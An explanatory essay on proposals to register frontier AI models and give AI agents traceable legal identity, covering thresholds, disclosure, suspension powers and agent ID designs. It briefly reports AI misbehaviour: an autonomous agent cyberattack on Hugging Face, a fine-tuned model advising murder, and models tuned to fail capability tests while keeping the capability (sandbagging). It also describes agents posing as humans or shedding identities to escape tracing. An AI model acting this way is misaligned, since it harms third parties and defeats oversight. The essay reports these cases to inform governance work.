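# Registration and Legal Identity for Frontier AI Models and AI Agents

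## Why Hadfield wants AI registered

Registration is a legal duty to make oneself known to a public authority before taking part in an activity. Companies register before they trade, doctors register before they practise, and owners register their cars. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments should extend this duty to artificial intelligence. Developers would register frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the most advanced ones deployed so far. AI agents would carry a registered identity when they do business. An agent here is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it with tools, for example by sending email or making purchases.

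Both proposals are for registration, which in itself requires less than licensing. A registrant only has to declare who it is and, in some schemes, what it has built, while a licensee must meet a set standard, as lawyers must before a state admits them to practice. Hadfield claims that AI lacks even this basic requirement, and that much of what people want from AI law depends on it.

The proposals took shape over three years and differ from text to text. The first, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), covered only models. It called for a confidential government registry and a ban on using any large model not listed there. The three wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was Carnegie's president at the time, and Tim O'Reilly runs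 a technology publisher. In 2024, Hadfield and three co-authors wrote a longer report on model registries for the research group Convergence Analysis.

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, a commentary for Fortune in October 2024, Hadfield (2024) extended her call for registration to agents, but held that the most powerful models should be registered first. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, set out two ways of making agents accountable without choosing either. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, an article for the journal PNAS, presented the model and agent registries together and added a third proposal, regulatory markets, in which governments would license private firms to regulate AI companies.

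In the latest text, published in the online publication AI Frontiers in August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) described an identity scheme for agents that would need no new legislation or government body. Companies could begin by adopting existing technical standards. Hadfield had argued in the PNAS article that private schemes can handle only their own members and the parties to a transaction, and that relations with everyone else require a public register. She and her co-authors do not explain the change. Hadfield also has ties to two companies that a model registry would bind. Her curriculum vitae lists five years as a policy adviser to OpenAI, ending in 2023, and a current part-time research post at Google.

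### What a register does

Company registration is the clearest example. Hadfield writes in Fortune that anyone starting a business in an American state has to file a unique legal name, a physical address and the name of a person others can sue if the business breaks the rules. These details matter in starting a lawsuit because the court must have authority over the defendant, which for an individual often depends on a home address, and the claimant must formally deliver the legal papers (service of process).

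Suppose a company receives a truckload of goods and doesn't pay. The supplier looks the company up in the register, finds its address and its designated recipient for legal papers, and serves the papers there. It doesn't need to find out who owns the shares or which manager placed the order. A company from another state usually has to name a local recipient. Third parties do much of the work of enforcing registration. Banks must check that a business is registered before opening an account for it, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work.

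People who live among neighbours they know can do without legal identity. Hadfield and Koh argue that it developed with trade and cities, once people had to deal with strangers. As early as the fourth century BCE, the Qin dynasty in China imposed surnames on its population for taxation, forced labour and conscription. In ancient Athens, a man whose father's village unit had registered him as a citizen could own land and go to court to enforce a contract. Modern registers both impose obligations and grant rights, and they cover objects as well as people. A car, for example, has a unique identification number and an entry with the motor vehicle department.

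### Legible to whom?

Hadfield borrows the political scientist James Scott's term "legibility" for what these registers have in common. Legibility is the degree to which a state can see and identify the people and things it governs. She applies the term to two separate problems: governments cannot see into frontier models, and courts cannot reach AI agents.

In Hadfield's account, governments had adequate visibility into AI until late 2022. It mostly came as a narrow tool inside a product or a process, such as a credit decision, and the authorities already knew the company responsible, such as a bank or a device maker. Large language models have no single use, so a regulator who examines one use at a time misses what the uses have in common. She points out that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the things that run on it. No one can yet predict how a model will behave from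 the way its makers built it, either. She gives the example of a model that researchers trained further on samples of insecure computer code. It wrote insecure code, but it also began advising people unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

A few companies hold what knowledge there is about frontier models, and they protect it with trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, but academic laboratories cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model to study it. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, yet Bengio and Hinton think AI threatens human existence, while LeCun thinks the idea is ridiculous. A government that knows only what companies volunteer has little basis for judging who is right. A registry would give officials some facts, in confidence, and they could decide about rules afterwards.

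A party wronged by an AI agent may have nobody to name in a lawsuit. Hadfield's standard illustration comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now heads AI at Microsoft. In 2023 he proposed testing advanced agents by giving one $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. To pass, Hadfield writes in the PNAS article, the agent might commission a market survey and hire people. It would sign contracts with suppliers and contracts for warehousing and delivery, with terms on insurance and on who bears a loss. It would also set prices, take customers' orders, and either comply with product regulations or choose not to. The Fortune commentary adds controlling a bank account, making copies of itself for specialised tasks, and replying to claims of copyright infringement or breach of contract.

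A supplier, worker, customer or official may want to know whom to sue. Somebody must also have the right to sue if a supplier defrauds the business.

Hadfield calls it "glib" to answer that the user who gave the instruction is responsible. The user may have started the agent months before, and when Hadfield wrote for Fortune, no specific rule required users to identify themselves at each step. Even where a claimant can trace the user, tracing costs money. People enforce their rights less often when enforcement is expensive, and wrongdoers learn to count on that. Even once the user is found, a court may not hold them responsible for conduct that nobody foresaw.

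Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also start from the question of which AI did it. They say the law must answer this before it can hold anyone accountable, and that the answer is unusually hard to find because software can copy, split and merge. Desai (2026) is less worried. He argues that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of the fears about agents, in particular through client-server design, where a user's program must send its requests to a server whose operator can refuse or log them. This protects a bank or a shop, but it does less for the person Hadfield has in mind, a stranger who needs a name and an address for court papers.

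Hadfield has more evidence that registration is urgent than she did when she wrote the PNAS article. The agents available in mid-2025 could not buy groceries until the user typed in a name and card details, and she called the technology's future "a question mark". A year later, the August 2026 article cited a report from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%. Hadfield and colleagues also point to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously. The attack is strong evidence of autonomy but weaker evidence for a register, because it was eventually traced to OpenAI without one. They reply that the next attacker may cover its tracks, or that an agent may be running with no human behind it.

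### Scott's warning

Hadfield takes the history of registration almost unchanged from Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), though Scott is an awkward ally for anyone proposing a register. Scott began by asking why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads, itinerants and runaway slaves, and came to see a general problem of government. The premodern state was "partially blind" and knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or whereabouts. States tried to fix this with permanent surnames, population registers, standard measures and land maps.

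Hadfield does not take up the other half of Scott's book, whose subtitle is *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. To make a society legible, officials replaced intricate local practices with a standard grid that suited their own purposes. Scott compares the result to a modern beehive, whose neat removable frames are designed for the beekeeper, who can inspect the colony and take the honey. He writes that officials can also manipulate a society they can read in this way.

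Scott did not oppose registers as such. He argued in the same book that legibility only made the worst disasters possible. They also required a ruling faith in grand planning, an authoritarian state determined to act on it, and a civil society too weak to resist. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online journal Cato Unbound, observes that official names exist to guide a "stranger" who lacks local knowledge. Sometimes the stranger is welcome, and Scott wrote elsewhere that a person bleeding on Route 77 is glad that the ambulance crew knows which road that is.

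*Promiscuous, Productive Ideas* (2010), a contribution to the Cato Unbound exchange, quoted Scott's remark that local elites deliberately kept society opaque to resist the state. The economist Brad DeLong, in his reply to Scott, added that people whom the state cannot see may be at the mercy of local strongmen. An AI developer guarding its trade secrets looks more like those elites than like the peasants, so the case for shielding it from the state's view is weaker than the case for shielding a village.

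Scott's warning still applies to a model registry in one respect. Officials who receive figures for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) may regulate models by those figures because they are easy to compare, and overlook whatever the form doesn't cover, which could include how a model behaves among millions of users. Registering agents also puts people's privacy at risk. Most agents handle purchases, contracts and errands for somebody, so a record of the agent is partly a record of that person. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this, and want agent IDs to collect little data, under clear rules about who may use it.

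### Infrastructure and "normal technology"

Both registries rest on a distinction Hadfield has drawn since 2012 between substantive rules and legal infrastructure. Substantive rules set out what people may and may not do, such as a rule that an employer's AI hiring tool must not discriminate. Legal infrastructure is the set of rules, institutions and processes that produce substantive rules and put them into effect. Hadfield complains that the debate over AI is nearly all about substantive rules. By mid-2025, US state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills to regulate AI, and she thinks they took for granted the infrastructure needed to carry out those bills.

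Liability for agents illustrates her point. A legislature might make the user strictly liable for whatever an agent does, or it might choose the developer of the underlying model. Both are substantive choices, and under both the claimant has to identify the user or developer. If the legislature made the agent itself the defendant, courts would need a record of the agent and its assets. All three options require a register. The argument's main attraction is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about who should pay for the damage, could still agree to build one.

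Registration is harder to separate from regulation in practice, because a register would do little without consequences, and adding them makes it a form of regulation. The 2023 proposal would make it unlawful to use an unregistered model, which is a rule about what people may do. Somebody also has to decide which models must be registered and what conduct would make a developer lose its registration.

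Hadfield's larger premise is that transformative AI will overwhelm existing legal methods. She writes that it is not "normal technology" that those methods can regulate on their own. The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their definition of "normal" includes electricity and the internet, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Hadfield differs from them in expecting new autonomous actors in the economy, which the law does not yet recognise.

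Hadfield's views on institutions are closer to those of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan than the slogan suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three call advanced AI transformative and criticise people who treat existing governance as a fixed point to which technology must conform. They see institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but also as needing "serious reforms". Hadfield could agree with that. They disagree with Hadfield about speed, because they expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities.

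If businesses adopt agents slowly, courts will see few disputes at first, and legislators can learn which registers they need before building them. If millions of agents arrive within a year or two, the disputes will come before the registers. Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence for slower adoption. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests. Running a shop for several months is very open-ended work, so Suleyman's million-dollar agent may be further off than its promoters think. But an agent that can only place orders could still leave a supplier unpaid. For these simpler agents, Cloudflare's figures favour Hadfield, although requesting a web page is far from signing a contract.

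## How a registry of frontier models would work

Hadfield's proposal for a model registry has kept the same outline since 2023. Developers would report to the government before releasing an advanced model, and customers would use only registered models. The 2023 Carnegie article sketches this in a few paragraphs. Most of the detail comes from *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a Convergence Analysis report that Hadfield co-wrote. The 2026 PNAS article adds a way to halt a model that turns out to be dangerous.

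### Which models qualify

In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wanted the threshold near GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and slightly above it. McKernon and colleagues put example numbers on the idea. A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these tests:

- training with at least 10^26 operations;
- training on at least 10^14 tokens, the small units (often a word or part of one) into which developers divide training data;
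- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning the adjustable values that the model uses when it runs;
- training with at least 10^23 operations, together with either training data mainly about a listed high-risk field or a demonstrated ability to make that field easier to enter.

The listed fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological data and weapons, cyberattacks, and an AI system's ability to copy or improve itself.

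The first three tests overlap. Engineers estimate training compute at roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model trained on 10^14 tokens passes 10^26 operations once it has about 1.7×10^11 active parameters. The token test therefore adds only smaller models trained on unusually large amounts of data, and the parameter test adds only very large models trained on comparatively little data.

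Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3×10^11 active parameters, using 6×10^25 operations on 4×10^13 tokens. The model falls well short of the first three thresholds. It has 600 times the compute that the fourth test requires, but its training data is general, so it meets that test only if somebody has shown that it makes, say, cyberattacks easier. McKernon and colleagues don't say who has to show this, and they don't require developers to run any particular evaluation. A developer that never tested for hacking skills could release the model unregistered, and outsiders could demonstrate those skills only after its release.

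By 2026, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could be at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov noted in a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

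McKernon and colleagues expected their numbers to become outdated. They cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. Over the 27 months from their report to Kaplan's post, it would fall by a factor of eight to ten, making the equivalent of their 10^26 figure about 10^25. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Anthropic has also favoured a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-interest.

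A lower compute threshold would require more models to be registered. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who rely on compute must either cope with many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. But as training becomes more efficient, regulators would have to lower the threshold to include small but capable models, so no single threshold can both include those models and keep the registry short. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sensibly proposes using compute only to select models for closer examination, and adding other measures as the technology changes.

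Hadfield also answers in the PNAS article that the threshold was meant to mark where the government's knowledge runs out, not to estimate where the danger begins. Including some harmless models is therefore less of a problem. But officials would know as little as before about the efficient model that stays off the register.

Developers also release many versions of the same model. McKernon and colleagues would let them register a family of models and describe only its most capable member in full. A later version would need its own full entry only if it exceeded that member by 20% in size, compute, training data or performance on a test of a dangerous capability. If the most capable member was trained with 2×10^26 operations, the developer would only have to list the name of a version trained with 2.3×10^26, but would have to file a full entry for one trained with 2.5×10^26. If each listed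 version became the new baseline, a developer could double the compute through five successive increases of 15% without filing a full entry. A time limit would eventually close this loophole, though McKernon and colleagues give the limit as three years in one passage and two in another.

### What developers disclose, and to whom

Under the 2023 article's proposal, developers would report a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself or its data files. The much longer 2024 form also covers the developer's legal name, address and emergency contact. The developer would report parameters and compute to within 10% each, and training tokens to within 5%. It would describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough to copy it. It would also report its security measures, any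 evaluation results and its plans for monitoring the model after release, and would check the entry twice a year.

McKernon and colleagues chose not to ask for detailed hardware information, partly because a leaked list of data centres would help saboteurs. They also chose not to ask initially where the training data came from, because developers guard this closely and disclosing it can expose them to lawsuits. Hadfield's 2026 version does ask for this, which could make it much less welcome to developers.

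All of this would go to the government in confidence. The 2023 article proposed a secure office in the US Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and suggested that existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might allow the registry to start without new legislation. Under the 2024 design, the public could use a portal only to check whether a model is registered. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets, but the registry would still hold many companies' secrets in one place. McKernon and colleagues themselves mention the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

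### The buyer's duty and the off-switch

The registry would rely on customers for much of its enforcement. The ban on using unregistered models proposed in 2023 applied to everyone, including private individuals and government bodies. A year later, McKernon and colleagues conceded that prosecuting every member of the public who used one would waste public money. They expected the ban to work mainly between businesses. A phone maker, for example, would look up a model's identifier before building the model into a product, and would probably want the developer to guarantee in the contract that the registration was valid. Fines would rise with the scale of use and, for large organisations, with annual turnover.

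By 2026, Hadfield described penalties only for commercial purchasers. These would still cover a developer's most important customers, and foreign companies would also have to register to sell in the market.

The consequences of losing registration have changed more. In 2023, de-registration was a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. The 2024 report relied on fines and lost sales. In the PNAS article, suspension becomes an "off-switch" for dangerous models. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, the registry could suspend models that might share it, and commercial customers would have to stop using them. For this to work quickly, a customer's software would have to check the registration continually, possibly with every request it sends to the model. A hospital or bank that had built a service on the model would lose that service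 as soon as the model was suspended, and Hadfield doesn't discuss what notice it should get.

### What existing laws collect

Several laws already require AI companies to report to governments, but they collect different things and mostly leave the buyer alone.

| Law | Main coverage | What the authorities receive | Who else must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations, which the Act presumes to pose systemic risk | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it; technical documents on request | Nobody for these models; public authorities for high-risk systems |
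| China's algorithm rules | Algorithms able to shape public opinion or mobilise people | Provider's name, field of use and self-assessment, within ten working days of launch | App stores, for apps that generate or alter media |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nobody |
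| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Broadly the same developers as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a statement identifying a large developer and its owners | Nobody |

The EU keeps a separate database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education and law enforcement. Article 26 of the AI Act forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system if they find it isn't in the database. This is a narrow version of the duty Hadfield would place on buyers, since it binds only public authorities and covers uses of AI, not frontier models. China's 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, place a similar duty on app stores, which must verify an app's filing and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Neither law requires an ordinary business to check that the model it buys is registered.

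Developers must publish most of the information that California's law requires, including a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Hadfield's registry would instead give officials technical details that the public would not see.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report on security and on safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. As of September 2024, McKernon and colleagues had found no model that qualified. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

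The United States still has no registration regime for commercial frontier models. Hadfield states in the PNAS article that the country has none specific to AI at all, but this was already too broad. The 2024 report she co-wrote describes a New York City register, dating from a 2019 mayoral order, of the algorithmic tools that city agencies use. SB 53 requires reports but doesn't create a list of approved or registered models. New York's disclosure statement will be the closest thing to registration, but it identifies companies, and a customer can't use it to check whether a particular model may be used.

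### Models that never leave the lab

All these proposals tie registration to deployment, so they miss a model that a company uses only internally. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could cause harm before release, for instance if someone stole its weights or its developers lost control of it during testing. They also knew that other industries register earlier, as drug makers do before clinical trials. They still chose deployment because an unfinished model has no final test results to report, and because developers build many experimental versions that nobody outside the company uses.

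This was a reasonable compromise in 2024, but it now leaves out some of the most capable models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A registry that required registration only at deployment would list none of the three, so it could not meet the 2023 article's goal of discovering who is *training* the most sophisticated models.

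Anthropic agrees that outsiders lack this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The 2024 registration form covers none of these. California's summaries of risk from internal use go further than Hadfield's proposal on this point, although they apply only to the largest developers. A registry could take the same approach, with developers filing a short notice when they start using a large model internally and the full entry when they release it.

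### Weights that anyone can download

Suspension works best when a model runs on its developer's servers. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, there is no single point at which to cut off access, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge. A company that kept using the model commercially would still risk a fine, but a suspension would not stop a criminal with a private copy.

Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it runs downloaded weights for its own purposes. She considers this not yet pressing because, she writes, open-weight models are "considerably smaller than GPT4" and so fall outside her definition of a frontier model. Her claim about their size is doubtful if size is measured by training compute. Meta reported using 3.8×10^25 operations to train its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, while outside estimates for GPT-4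 are around 2×10^25.

A dangerous open-weight model can be stopped only before its release, and Hadfield's registry has no power to refuse a model at that point because it sets no safety standard. McKernon and colleagues expect that open models may eventually need stricter checks before release. If so, another law would have to require those checks, and the registry would supply the list of models to which that law applies.

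### Registration or licence?

The 2024 report rules out licensing and mandatory standards, and the PNAS article proposes "just disclosure". A company that files a complete form gets its registration. But officials who can suspend a model for being dangerous need some standard for how much danger is too much, and a developer that wants to stay on the market will try to meet that standard even if it is unwritten.

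*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) warns that registration and licensing often merge in practice. It gives the example of pesticide registration in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Hadfield lists pesticide registration among her precedents without mentioning this. China's filing system has also moved towards licensing. It began by requiring basic details and a self-assessment, and by 2024 a draft standard would have required chatbots to answer a set share of questions "correctly".

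American courts would consider what a registry does as well as what it is called. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argue that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, though not enough to rule out regulation, and that a licensing agency would also need clear legal authority and proper procedures. A suspension power with no stated grounds and no appeal would be easy to challenge in court. In a commentary on a White House proposal to vet models, the American Enterprise Institute argues that approval before release favours established companies, which can absorb the cost more easily than start-ups. This objection applies only weakly to a form made up mostly of facts the developer already has, but it would be stronger if companies began paying for extensive tests to protect themselves against suspension.

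Hadfield's description is fair for entry to the register, because officials have nothing to approve. But the off-switch is a regulatory power and needs the usual limits, such as a defined threat, a short time limit and quick access to a judge. The EU has been more open about this. Its AI Act expressly lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and sets procedures for doing so.

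### Could officials use the data?

Guha and colleagues, including Cuéllar, who helped propose the registry in 2023, wrote the most detailed critique of its feasibility. They doubt that regulators would have the staff or the authority to verify what developers tell them. They point to the US register of clinical trials, where almost 55% of trials in a sample violated federal reporting rules. Sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

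They also worry about the number of models, noting that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000. This is less of a problem for Hadfield's proposal, which covers only frontier models. The upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast is about 300 models, which a small office could read through, and grouping them into families would shorten the list.

Checking the information developers submit would be much harder. The 2024 report calls for a developer's compute figure to fall within 10% of "an independent assessment", but assigns nobody to make one. Developers may also design models to avoid the rules. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower chip that fell below the limit. Guha and colleagues suggest that an AI company could similarly adjust a model to fail a capability test while keeping the capability.

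McKernon and colleagues reply that a government would gain the expertise it lacks by running a registry, so they oppose contracting the work out. They cite Boeing as a warning, because US aviation regulators let the company certify parts of its own aircraft and investigators later found failings in that process. There is also some evidence that registration improves honesty even when checks are imperfect. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that hedge funds misreported less after registration became mandatory.

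They still want regulators to know what decision the information will serve before collecting it, whereas Hadfield would collect it first. The simplest entries, which are names, versions and contact details, satisfy both views. When reports of an AI incident arrive, these entries alone would tell officials whether the reports concern the same model, who made it and whom to call.

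## How AI agents would be registered and identified

In the 2024 Fortune commentary, Hadfield proposed that anyone who deploys an agent to make transactions online would have to register it, and anyone who deals with the agent would have to check its registration. She called this "a minimal first step", although the duty to check would fall on every shop, supplier and customer that deals with an agent, a much larger group than the buyers of frontier models.

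The commentary doesn't say who would run the register, but the PNAS article does. In it, Hadfield argues that agents need "public, durable, and traceable identification" under a regime created by law. As with models, officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law or failed to meet training standards. In August 2026, she and her co-authors published a much more detailed design that drops both the public register and the general duty to check.

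### The August 2026 design

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a scheme that came out of a two-day workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The registry then issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID. They compare it to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the registry find the owner. Unlike a licence plate, which is the same for everyone who sees it, a pairwise identifier in existing online identity systems is different for each site, so that two sites can't match their records on the same user.

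The registry also stores an agent profile, which would normally list the underlying AI model, the evaluations of the model or agent, the company providing the agent, the principal's identity, what the agent may do, and who authorised it. A counterparty can ignore all this, confirm only that the PPID exists, or query parts of the profile if the agent permits it. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process, after the agent has caused harm.

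Agents would have to disclose more information before some activities, which might include opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. People similarly need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

### One purchase, from registration to court

Suppose Ana Ruiz, a sole trader, runs an online furniture shop through an AI agent. A café orders 40 chairs, pays $6,000 in advance and never receives them.

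Before opening the shop, Ruiz registers the agent. The registry now has her name and address, and the profile states that the agent may accept orders of up to $10,000, but the café doesn't know any of this.

When the café places its order, its owner can see the agent's PPID. If she ignores it, she has only the shop's name and a payment record. If she confirms that the PPID exists, she knows that someone is answerable for the shop, but not who. If she queries the agent's profile, she can learn that the agent is authorized to make a sale of this size, and she can refuse to pay until it discloses Ruiz's name. The registry may also learn from her query that the café is dealing with Ruiz's agent.

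The chairs don't arrive, and the agent stops replying. The café's owner can sue Ruiz straight away if she asked for the name earlier, but if she only confirmed the code, she must first go through a legal process to open the escrow and find out whom to sue. American claimants already do this with anonymous internet users by suing a "John Doe" and asking the court to order the internet provider to name its customer. The café could do the same with the registry, but few people would pay a lawyer to do so over $6,000. Once the café has a name and address, the case can proceed, although the court must still decide whether Ruiz is liable for what her agent did.

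With the PNAS article's public register, the café could look Ruiz up as it would a company. Hadfield's argument that people enforce their rights less often when enforcement is expensive therefore counts against the newer design. But that design protects the privacy of everyone whose agent behaves well. It would make sense to require agents that sell to the public to display their principal's name, as many countries already require of online shops, while letting agents that buy for consumers keep their pseudonyms.

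### Public or private registries

By Hadfield's argument in the PNAS article, a private registry can't serve an outsider like a photographer whose picture Ruiz's agent copied without permission. The August design partly meets this objection, because third parties could also send requests to the registry, and courts can order private companies to hand over records. But the photographer never dealt with the agent and may have no PPID to quote. If Ruiz never registered, the registry would have no record to provide, and only a law can make every operator register.

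Private registries also have a conflict of interest if the operators they register pay their fees. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A registry that competes for operators' business would have a similar reason not to look closely at the names they give.

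The advantage of a private scheme is that it can start now. HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines favoured sites that used it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) expect that large companies could put similar pressure on agents. But an HTTPS certificate mainly shows that a site's operator controls its web address, which a computer can check automatically and cheaply. Checking that a person exists and lives where they say they do is slower and costs more.

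### Operators who want to hide

A fraudster who doesn't register under the August design loses only the customers who insist on a PPID. The fraudster would lose far more under the Fortune proposal, because every law-abiding bank, supplier and customer would have to turn an unregistered agent away.

Even a compulsory check works only if the counterparty knows it is dealing with an agent. One commenter on Hadfield and colleagues' article objected that the scheme assumes agents will present their credentials voluntarily. An operator could have the agent pose as a human customer. As a stopgap, Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and behavioural tests that websites use to detect bots, but they admit that these are unreliable. An operator might also borrow or steal another agent's ID, or pay somebody without assets to register as the principal. A stolen ID could lead investigators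 to an innocent person, so an ID should never be the only evidence against anyone.

Compulsory checks would therefore work best at the few services that most operators have to use and that already identify their customers, such as banks. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that operators could still avoid the checks by using cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer.

Investigators might also be able to identify an operator who never registered. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a recognisable marker, called a "canary", in material that the agent reads. The company whose model runs the agent then searches its records for the marker to identify the customer. Simple word-based markers achieved near-perfect detection when the operator wasn't trying to hide. For operators who filter or rewrite what their agents read, the paper proposes markers carried by the meaning of the text,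 which are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task. This approach needs a company with records to search, so it would not find somebody running a downloaded model on private hardware.

### Copies, branches and mergers

A company has one registered name and exists until it formally dissolves, whereas an agent can run in many places at once, disappear, and start again from a saved state. Hadfield recognised this difficulty in Fortune but thought it "eminently doable" for the law to draw an artificial boundary around an agent, as it does around a company.

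Chan and colleagues drew one in their 2024 paper. They would give an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. The ID has a part for the system and a part for the instance, and it can link to other information, such as past incidents. Companies that run AI systems for users would follow these rules:

- A saved session that the user reloads keeps its ID, since its history still affects how it behaves.
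- If a user asks for an alternative reply and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.
- A system made by combining several instances gets a new ID, linked to those of its parts, which may go on running separately.
- A model that a user has trained further gets a new system identifier, linked to the original's.

The links matter most when an agent divides up its work. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates sub-agents, perhaps on several companies' systems, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police might also trace the agent and user through internet addresses, but more slowly.

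Users can easily break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session, or by running a program on their own computer that combines two hosted agents without either host noticing. To detect this, companies would have to compare what users type in different sessions, which Chan and colleagues consider too invasive for most purposes.

Much of this doesn't matter for the café as long as Ruiz is responsible for every copy. If her agent splits into one that takes orders and one that handles refunds, the registry would link both to her. Identification is harder when agents with different principals merge, because the registry then needs a rule for who is responsible for the merged agent.

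Identifying an agent also becomes harder when a penalty or bad reputation attaches to the agent itself. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of "identity shedding", where an agent keeps its money and abilities but discards its record and debts. The paper proposes credentials that nobody can transfer from one agent to another. This would stop an agent with a bad record from taking over another agent's clean record, but its operator could still copy the software and apply for a new credential, so the registry would have to record penalties against the principal too.

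Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want a system that tracks an agent's ancestry and works whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. An agent that lasts 20 milliseconds can't wait for a registry to check its principal's address, so it would have to inherit its parent's registration.

### How ready the standards are

An agent also has to prove that the ID it presents is its own. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the counterparty, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against tampering, and digital signatures protect against forgery. For the third attack, they suggest adapting C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media come from. None of these techniques verifies that the information in an ID is true or current. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI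 had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the model's risks and testing.

OAuth, a standard that lets people use one account to log in elsewhere, can already show which account an agent is using on a website. But it doesn't cover dealings between agents, and it can't link one agent's activities across different services. Hadfield and colleagues point to other existing and proposed standards that fill some of these gaps. They support verifiable claims about an agent and its principal, narrow permissions that the principal can withdraw, payments backed by proof of what the user intended, and lasting records of what the agent did.

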